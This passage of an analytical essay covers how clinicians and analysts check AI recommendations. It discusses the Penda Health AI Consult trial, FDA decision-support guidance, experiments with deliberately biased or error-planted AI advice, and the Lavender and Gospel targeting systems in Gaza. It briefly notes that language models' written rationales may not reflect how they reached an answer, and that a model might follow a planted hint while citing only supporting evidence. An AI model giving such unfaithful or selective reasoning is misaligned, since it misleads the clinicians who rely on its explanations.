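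The open models that Xu and colleagues tested are small and mostly a few years old. They also ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but without these models' reasoning text, they could only observe that the answers followed a similar pattern. Stronger models may well do better, but a hospital that buys one has no particular reason to assume so, and it can't run the test if the seller withholds the reasoning text.

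### AI Consult in Nairobi

Advice can be useful even if its rationale is unfaithful. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model called AI Consult to review its clinicians' decisions. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of giving half the clinicians access to the tool.

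AI Consult runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. After each important field, such as diagnosis or medication, it sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a rationale for the colour and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, yellow is a notice the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. If GPT-4o writes the three parts in the order the paper lists them, it writes the colour before the rationale, so it can't have used the written rationale to choose the colour.

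Penda randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to AI Consult. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and compared 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it. (That makes 39,579, although the abstract gives 39,849.) A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period from 1 March:

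| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. But when two raters judged the same visit, they agreed on whether there was a treatment error only modestly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

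The benefit to patients is less certain. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The physicians also rated written records, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. That could be one reason history-taking improved most. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

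OpenAI funded the study, helped with the analysis and reporting, and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random assignment and blinded rating make it harder for OpenAI's interests to affect the result, but an evaluation by people with no stake in GPT-4o would be more convincing.

In the first month, when clinicians had access to the tool but no extra support, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group, where the tool ran without showing clinicians its alerts. The comparison with colleagues gave clinicians an incentive to clear red alerts, which is useful when an alert is right but risky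 when it's wrong.

Clinicians at Penda can judge the colours by their track record without trusting the rationales. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. A red alert therefore deserves a second look, and a green one doesn't rule out an error. The study didn't test AI Consult without the rationales, so it can't show whether they contributed to the benefit.

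### One recommendation, checked

A clinician who gets a recommendation with a citation can check whether the source exists, whether the model describes it accurately and whether it applies to the patient. Suppose a doctor gives a language model the case from Norden's slides, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The model recommends chemotherapy with bevacizumab and cites a randomised trial in which patients who got the combination lived longer than those who got chemotherapy alone. The model's reply and the details of the trial are invented for this example.

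| Question | What the doctor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Looks up the title and authors in a medical database | Yes |
| Does it say what the model claims? | Reads the methods and the main result | Yes, patients lived about two months longer |
| Does it fit this patient? | Compares him with the trial's entry criteria and reads the drug's label | No, the trial excluded patients with serious bleeding, and the label warns against the drug |
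| Did it produce the recommendation? | Can't tell by reading | Unknown |

The first check takes a minute and the others perhaps fifteen. A doctor who stopped after the second check would have confirmed that the trial was real and its result correctly reported, but could still have given the man a drug that might kill him.

She could investigate the last question by experiment, much as a driver requests a second quote. She could delete the bleeding from the description and ask again several times, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. If the model recommends bevacizumab just as often without the bleeding, the bleeding probably had little influence on the advice. Ignoring it would be a serious fault, and she can detect that without knowing how the model works. If she has access to the search results, she can also remove the trial. But if the recommendation stays the same,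 she still won't know whether the trial mattered, because the model may have learned about it in training.

If the man isn't bleeding and meets the trial's entry criteria, the citation passes all three checks, and the doctor has a good argument for the treatment whether or not the trial led the model to recommend it. But she can't be sure the model considered the evidence against it. The record might say that a previous consultant favoured bevacizumab. The model could have followed that line, as it would a planted hint, and then cited the trial that supports the drug while leaving out one that found no benefit. Checking the citation wouldn't reveal the missing trial, so she would have to look up the current guideline herself.

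## What a clinician can check before treating

US law relies on clinicians to check some of the software that advises them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of this software through the 21st Century Cures Act. One condition of the exemption is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" of the recommendations. Developers can sell exempt software without FDA device review, so the clinician may be the only outsider who examines a recommendation before treatment.

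### Four criteria for an exemption

Software has to meet all four criteria in the law. The examples in the last column come from the FDA.

| Criterion | What it requires | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | The software doesn't analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors | A program that highlights abnormalities in a scan |
| 2. Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines | A risk score that uses genetic data with no established relevance |
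| 3. Recommendations | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | An insulin calculator for patients |
| 4. Independent review | It lets the professional review the basis of the recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them | A sepsis alarm |

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the law hasn't changed. Criterion 1 keeps AI for medical scans under regulation. It also treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a continuous glucose monitor's readings as a pattern.

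To satisfy Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
- the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, in plain language
- for each patient, the relevant details and any missing or unexpected values

The recommendation applies "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". The agency asks for an account of the sources and the logic, but not for the formula. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may meet the law in another way.

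Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects developers to give doctors. In one, a program suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developer tells doctors that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. That isn't enough, because doctors can't see which facts the program took from the patient's record, how the cases varied in breast density or ethnicity, or the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". In the other, a program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. This also falls short, because doctors can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

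The articles shown next to Watson for Oncology's rankings would not have been enough to meet this standard. For a ranked list of chemotherapies, the FDA expects the developer to give the basis of the ranking, which in Watson's case was the judgment of a few doctors at one hospital. It's less clear what a developer should disclose about a language model, because the guidance never mentions them. The agency wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a language model's written rationale may not reflect how it reached its answer. A developer could describe the training data and every test result and still be unable to explain that answer.

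### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA interprets Criterion 3 as allowing lists of options but not a specific output or directive. Its 2022 guidance attracted criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The revised guidance keeps this interpretation, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

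Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar for the FDA, went through pairs of similar programs:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
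| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

Showing one option saves time when only one is suitable. But the developer has to decide that before the clinician sees anything, and a clinician who sees a single antibiotic can't tell which others the software considered. The FDA's antibiotic example is a little surprising, since doctors can often choose between several suitable ones.

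The heart and back pain programs on the right remain regulated because the decisions are urgent. The FDA considers a clinician making such a decision "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which it defines to include missing a problem because no alert appeared. In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a failure of both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4, but it now counts only under Criterion 4. The National Law Review noticed some of the old wording in the 6 January version, and the 29 January correction removed it. The new leniency covers only a failure of Criterion 3, so a program that gives a single urgent recommendation stays regulated.

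The FDA would presumably regulate the AI Clinician's dose recommendations for septic shock, since the drugs may be needed within minutes. Such a program could still be sold, but the FDA can demand evidence about it instead of leaving the judgment to a doctor in a hurry.

For everything less urgent, the agency assumes that clinicians have enough time and training to notice wrong advice. Researchers have tested this assumption by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

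### Heatmaps that pointed away from the lungs

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. The AI was reasonably accurate for three of the six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three, for example by having it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

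About half of the participants also saw explanatory heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps revealed the fault in the biased cases by highlighting signs of age such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs and have no bearing on pneumonia.

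| What the clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Accurate AI with heatmap | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which could be chance. The interval for that effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps may help somewhat, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

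The clinicians judged cases in a survey, with no patient in front of them and no colleague to ask. When they had AI advice, it was biased half the time, far more often than one would hope to see in a hospital. The experiment tests the idea behind Criterion 4, that a clinician who can see what influenced a recommendation will reject a bad one. It doesn't test exempt software directly, because a program that reads X-rays fails Criterion 1.

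Heatmaps also add little when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review lists this study among its eight most reliable. Nagendran and colleagues likewise found no measurable effect when they added explanations to the AI Clinician's doses.

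### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Written advice is easier for doctors to interpret than a heatmap, which takes some skill. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested written advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual references.

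Half of the doctors got ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of them. Three physicians who didn't know which version each doctor had seen scored the doctors' answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
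|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six patients, but the advice contained errors for only three. If scores fell only in those three cases, the loss there was about twice the average, or 28 points in the reasoning score. The doctors could ignore the advice, but about 70% of them used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

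This result complicates the FDA's distinction between urgent and other decisions. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, far more than an emergency allows, and had recently been trained in this task. The training may have been poor, or the doctors might have done even worse without it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 22 doctors in each group, all from one country. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled doctors, six more than the results cover.

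In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the doctors were offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

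The traffic light shows doctors where to look harder, though it gives no medical reason. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. It probably also overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, models that learned from similar text may well share them and rate the advice green.

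### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail because they improve a decision only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer. An explanation of how the AI reached the answer usually doesn't help with that, even if it's faithful.

In their clearest example, an AI's answer is that a maze has a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Together they can then do better than either could alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person, because the person catches bad paths quickly and has to solve only those mazes. A bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists, so the check can confirm the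 AI's answer but can't refute it.

Explanations don't help in this way with sepsis treatment. A doctor can confirm every value that a program lists as an influence and still not know whether to give a vasopressor, because no quick test shows the best dose. If the list matches her expectations, it may just make her more confident.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five where it did so, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three they did, but they performed equally well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves and already knew the results. The pattern would be more convincing if someone had predicted the outcomes of new experiments from the explanations alone.

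Some medical advice does resemble the maze. In one of the FDA's examples, software warns a doctor not to give a certain type of beta blocker to a patient with asthma. If the warning shows the diagnosis in the record and the relevant line of the drug's label, the doctor can check both in seconds, whether a simple rule or a neural network produced the warning.

The FDA's disclosure list mixes information that helps a doctor verify a recommendation, such as the full clinical studies and the drug's warnings, with information about the model. The "key variables" that the agency finds missing in the mammogram example are more like the influences in the sepsis example. They may reveal an absurd reason, as Jabbour's heatmaps did by highlighting bones as evidence of pneumonia, but many clinicians who saw those heatmaps still accepted the diagnosis. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may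 help people find faults in a model or predict whether it will work elsewhere. An engineer is more likely to have time for those tasks than a doctor with a patient waiting.

### Tested accuracy or reasons

If reasons are so hard to use, clinicians might rely on tests of accuracy instead. The philosopher Alex John London defends this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments had persuasive theories behind them but didn't work. London argues that where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, showing that a system is accurate at a defined task can matter more than explaining it. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand could then harm patients. The possible benefit of better accuracy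 is large, since *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million Americans a year.

People who want reasons, such as Rudin, can point to a case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). A system trained on hospital records produced a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. The researchers saw the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same pattern without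 anyone noticing.

A test on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The prediction was accurate only as long as nobody used it to decide treatment. London's argument therefore requires a test that measures what happens to patients when clinicians follow the advice. For most treatments, that means a randomised trial. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 is only an estimate, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

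Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current methods provide reasons, though they don't dispute that reasons would be valuable. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they discuss a heatmap that highlights part of a lung. The model may have detected signs of pneumonia there or reacted to the edge of the heart or to a texture that no human would notice. The heatmap looks the same in each case, and the doctor tends to assume the model's reason was the one she would have had. They advise against requiring such explanations for individual patients and recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals. They still consider explanations useful to developers and auditors looking for patterns across many cases.

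Jabbour's experiment, published two years later, supports them, and its heatmaps were easier to recognize as faulty than most because the highlighted areas were plainly wrong. But the asthma rule shows that someone should read the model where possible, preferably before the software reaches a clinic. Testing may show that a program is right for 90% of patients, but the clinician still has to decide whether the patient in front of her is among the other 10%.

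### Two minutes with an antibiotic

In this example, a 74-year-old woman has a bladder infection and no fever. The clinic's software recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, and lists its inputs: her symptoms, no hospital stay in the past year and no antibiotics in the past three months. The software resembles the FDA's antibiotic example, so the agency probably wouldn't enforce the medical device rules against it. The patient, the software's results and the times are invented.

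| Time | Check | What the doctor does | What she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:40 | Input | Reads the inputs to the patient and asks if they are correct | The patient finished a course of the same antibiotic three weeks ago, from a walk-in clinic |
| 0:40–1:20 | Independent | Compares the patient's medicines with a drug reference | She takes spironolactone, and the combination can raise potassium to dangerous levels |
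| 1:20–1:40 | Reasoning | Opens the guideline that the software cites | The guideline advises against reusing an antibiotic the patient has just had |
| 1:40–2:00 | Track record | Looks up the hospital's results for the software | The drug worked against 85% of infections, but only 65% after recent antibiotics |

The first 40 seconds are the most useful. The patient's answer shows that an input was false and changes the track record that applies to her to 65%. The doctor has good grounds for rejecting the recommendation without knowing how the software works.

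Two minutes aren't enough to diagnose the patient again from the beginning. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors spent a median of 519 seconds on each written case with a language model and 565 seconds without one, about nine minutes either way. The model working alone scored higher than the doctors, so a doctor's unaided opinion isn't automatically better. Facts the software lacked, such as the earlier antibiotic, are a stronger reason to overrule it than disagreement alone.

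Some independent checks take longer. A pharmacist can confirm the interaction and suggest another drug in perhaps ten minutes. If the doctor asks a colleague for a second opinion, she should describe the symptoms before mentioning the recommendation. A urine culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacteria and tests which antibiotics stop them, takes a day or more. The doctor can start a different drug in the meantime and change it if the culture shows that it doesn't stop the bacteria.

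The clinician could tell from the guideline that the recommendation was unsuitable, but not why the software made it or whether it would have chosen another drug with the correct input. Before buying the software, the hospital should have changed one input at a time across many patient cases and checked whether the recommendations changed as they should.

The hospital also has to produce the track record. It could run the software on 400 past infections without showing doctors the results. Laboratories test the bacteria in a culture against several antibiotics, whichever one the patient received, so old records can show whether the recommended drug would have worked against them. The precision depends on the number of cases:

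```
margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

all infections:            340 of 400 = 85%, margin ± 3.5 points
after recent antibiotics:   26 of 40  = 65%, margin ± 15 points
```

For patients like this woman, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. A doctor who treats a few such patients a year could not work it out from her own experience, and the hospital would need several hundred to estimate it precisely.

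Before signing a contract, the hospital should also test the software with its own clinicians and include some planted errors, as Qazi and colleagues did. If the clinicians accept most of the errors, the hospital can't count on their review as a safeguard, however accurate the software is on average. The FDA's disclosure list is a reasonable starting point for questions to the vendor, particularly about which patients the data came from. The vendor should also have to announce every update, because the 85% applies only to the version the hospital tested.

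## Lavender and the selection of people as targets in Gaza

The doctor prescribing the antibiotic found the wrong input by asking her patient, but an intelligence analyst can't ask a man in Gaza whether he belongs to Hamas. The man doesn't know that a computer has scored him, and hardly anyone outside the army could notice if the score were wrong.

In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used such scores to choose people to bomb. The investigation appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed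 group. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots points out that Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, because people decide separately whether to strike.

### The officers' account and the army's

In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was prepared to kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer first had to establish the man's rank, his address and when he was home. After 7 October, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that Israel hadn't routinely tracked the junior members before the war and didn't know who they were.

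The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of the officers' account. The IDF (2024) published its own description of the software in June of that year and last updated the description on 19 October 2026.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups |
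| The 37,000 people | Lavender marked them as suspected militants, and their homes as possible targets | The database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" |
| Errors | The army knew that about 10% of those marked were wrong and accepted this | Staff regularly update and verify the data, and the software reduces errors |
| Review | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | An analyst assesses the intelligence, an authorised officer approves the target and a commander decides on each strike individually |

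The IDF's description doesn't include an error rate or the number of people in the database. It mostly describes the army's required procedures, whereas the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be accurate. The IDF says that Lavender can't be the sole basis for a target, but that doesn't establish how much else an analyst looks at in practice.

On 3 April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), the IDF said it didn't use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, had given a presentation about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool is either Lavender or another one with the same underlying technology.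 This isn't proven, and the IDF might have stopped using the tool by April 2024, but its denial is hard to reconcile with its own officer's presentation.

### Learning from a list of known militants

Programs that sort people into two groups usually learn from examples of both. An army has no confirmed list of civilians, because any stranger in its data could be an unknown militant. It has a fairly short list of people it considers militants, and data about everyone else. The method in the Unit 8200 presentation, positive-unlabelled learning, can learn from these alone.

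The IDF hasn't said that Lavender works this way, so the following describes the method in general. In a simple version, the program learns to tell the people on the list from the rest of the population:

```
P(on the list | data) = c × P(militant | data)

c = share of all militants who are on the list
```

Suppose 1,000 people have nearly identical data, 200 of them are militants, and the list contains a quarter of all militants. About 50 of the 1,000 are on the list, so the program estimates that each person has a 5% chance of being on it. Dividing 5% by 0.25 gives the correct chance that each person is a militant, 20%.

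This correction works only if the army knows roughly how many militants there are and the ones on its list are typical. If B. is right that Israel hadn't tracked the junior members, the militants on the list probably weren't typical. The scores may still rank people in a useful order, but a score of 80 needn't mean an 80% chance of being a militant.

Even a well-calibrated score would measure only how closely a man's data resemble those of the people on the list. It would not identify anything he had done, such as firing a rocket, or any role he held, such as commanding a platoon. The AI Clinician had a similar gap, since a doctor could learn from it only that her patient resembled others in state 312. An analyst can look for evidence against the claim that a man fired a rocket on Tuesday, but has no obvious way to refute the claim that he resembles people who might have.

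The training labels are the first untraceable step. A source who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that they trained Lavender partly on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, including civil defence workers, whom the source didn't consider militants. If civil defence workers are among the examples of militants, the program will give high scores to people who communicate like them, and an analyst looking at a score can't tell which examples produced it. The officers said Lavender wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

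Outsiders cannot trace the features, or characteristics, that raise a person's score because they are secret, and perhaps the analysts cannot either. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, list the data that Israel holds on people in Gaza, including phone locations, payments, movements and family ties. Human Rights Watch found some likely features in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, about a "target machine" much like Lavender. These features include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

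That last feature could be unreliable in a war. One of Abraham's sources said Palestinians changed phones constantly during the fighting, because they lost them or gave them to friends and relatives. Anyone who fled a bombed neighbourhood also had a new address. A pattern that helped identify militants in 2021 could have fitted many displaced families by the end of 2023. Nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender used this feature, or whether the army adjusted it.

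### A threshold that moved

Someone had to decide how high a score marked a person as a target. According to B., this threshold changed with the demand for targets. On days when too few people scored above it, the army attacked people with lower scores, and superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. He said the figure of 37,000 was a peak, and that the number changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the threshold for a Hamas operative.

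In the +972 opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) traces the pressure for more targets to the top of the government. About 48 hours into the war, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. According to the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the general replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

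An invented town of 100,000 people shows what happens when the threshold falls:

| Threshold | People marked | Militants among them | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the number of people marked from 2,000 to 4,000 but multiplies the errors by five, because 40% of the people added aren't militants. If an officer had measured a 10% error rate at 80 and kept quoting it after the change, the actual rate would be 25%.

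The army may have made this mistake. The officers said the army approved the wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were correctly identified. If the army later lowered the threshold, the sample's 10% error rate no longer applied. To judge how likely an identification was to be wrong, an analyst handed a name would also need to know the threshold in force that day, and the public accounts don't show whether anyone recorded it.

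If the two reported figures are accurate, Lavender wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, or 3,700. Sampling error alone makes this estimate imprecise. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, which puts the number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. It is unknown how many of the wrongly marked people the army attacked or killed.

It's also unclear what the check counted as a correct result. Abraham describes the sample as a test of whether people belonged to Hamas, but elsewhere describes the 10% as people who weren't in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government. The IDF's own rules allow strikes on members of the military wing and on people taking a direct part in the fighting, so a check that counted a Hamas civil servant as a correct result would understate how often Lavender marked people those rules don't allow the IDF to strike.

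B. said that everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that a grieving analyst makes more mistakes, but neither he nor the IDF gives the error rate of the older manual process, which is needed to check this. A soldier working alone also can't mark 37,000 people, so Lavender could wrongly mark more people in total even if its error rate were lower.

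### Twenty seconds for each name

The officers said that after the sample check, the army told them to treat Lavender's output as an order. They didn't have to find out why it had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. For a junior target, they only had to check that he was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a marked woman was probably an error. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*.

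If officers had reviewed all 37,000 people at this speed, the total would have been:

```
37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours
```

At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Half an hour per name would take 18,500 hours. The army's targeting directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank, and a hundred of them working 40 hours a week could finish in less than five weeks. Spending only 20 seconds on each name therefore looks more like a decision about priorities than a physical limit, although analysts had other work and the army wanted targets within days.

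One of Abraham's sources said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and he accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person.

B. describes a rule against officers forming their own judgment, so on his account automation bias isn't the main problem. The clinicians who accepted a biased diagnosis had been asked for their own judgment and were free to reject the diagnosis. The check B. made could catch a wrongly marked woman but never a wrongly marked man.

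### From a person to a house

The officers said the army preferred to strike junior militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. Surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, and other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a target appeared to have arrived home.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that tracks phones in this way, but did not confirm further technical details. The documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, gives a more recent description. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), the method uses children's words to confirm that their father is home.

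Even when a person's score is right, the army can get his location wrong. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too imprecise for such strikes. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Checking that the target was male would not have caught these errors. Sometimes the army bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody verified his presence in real time.

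The reported 10% may not cover these later failures. If, for illustration, the house were wrong in another 10% of cases, the army would have the right person in the right place 81% of the time. To examine a particular strike, investigators would need both the score and the record linking the phone to the man and to the house.

Errors at this stage also kill more people. The officers said that in the first weeks, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. The IDF says its procedures require it to assess expected civilian harm separately for every strike and forbid assessments by category.

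### Buildings and the Gospel

Lavender suggests people as targets, while a separate system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other structures. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) mentions bridges, tunnels and power installations among them. According to media reports collected by Human Rights Watch, the Gospel also lists the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The NZ Herald reports that when the army's pre-war list of targets ran low in late 2023, the Gospel could quickly generate hundreds more.

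The two systems reportedly gave analysts different things to examine. The officers say that Lavender's mark and the person's sex were enough to approve a target. The IDF says that the Gospel points analysts to objects that may have a military connection, and that analysts must then independently examine each suggestion "in light of the sources the suggestion is based on". An analyst who follows that procedure has sources to read. But there is less public information about the Gospel than about Lavender, and the IDF is again describing its rules rather than what analysts did.

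A building is also easier to check independently than a person, because a drone can film lorries entering a suspected weapons store but can't film membership of an organisation. This advantage disappears when a target suggested by the Gospel is the family home of a suspected militant, because the reason for attacking the building is then the claim about the person.

### What has emerged since 2024

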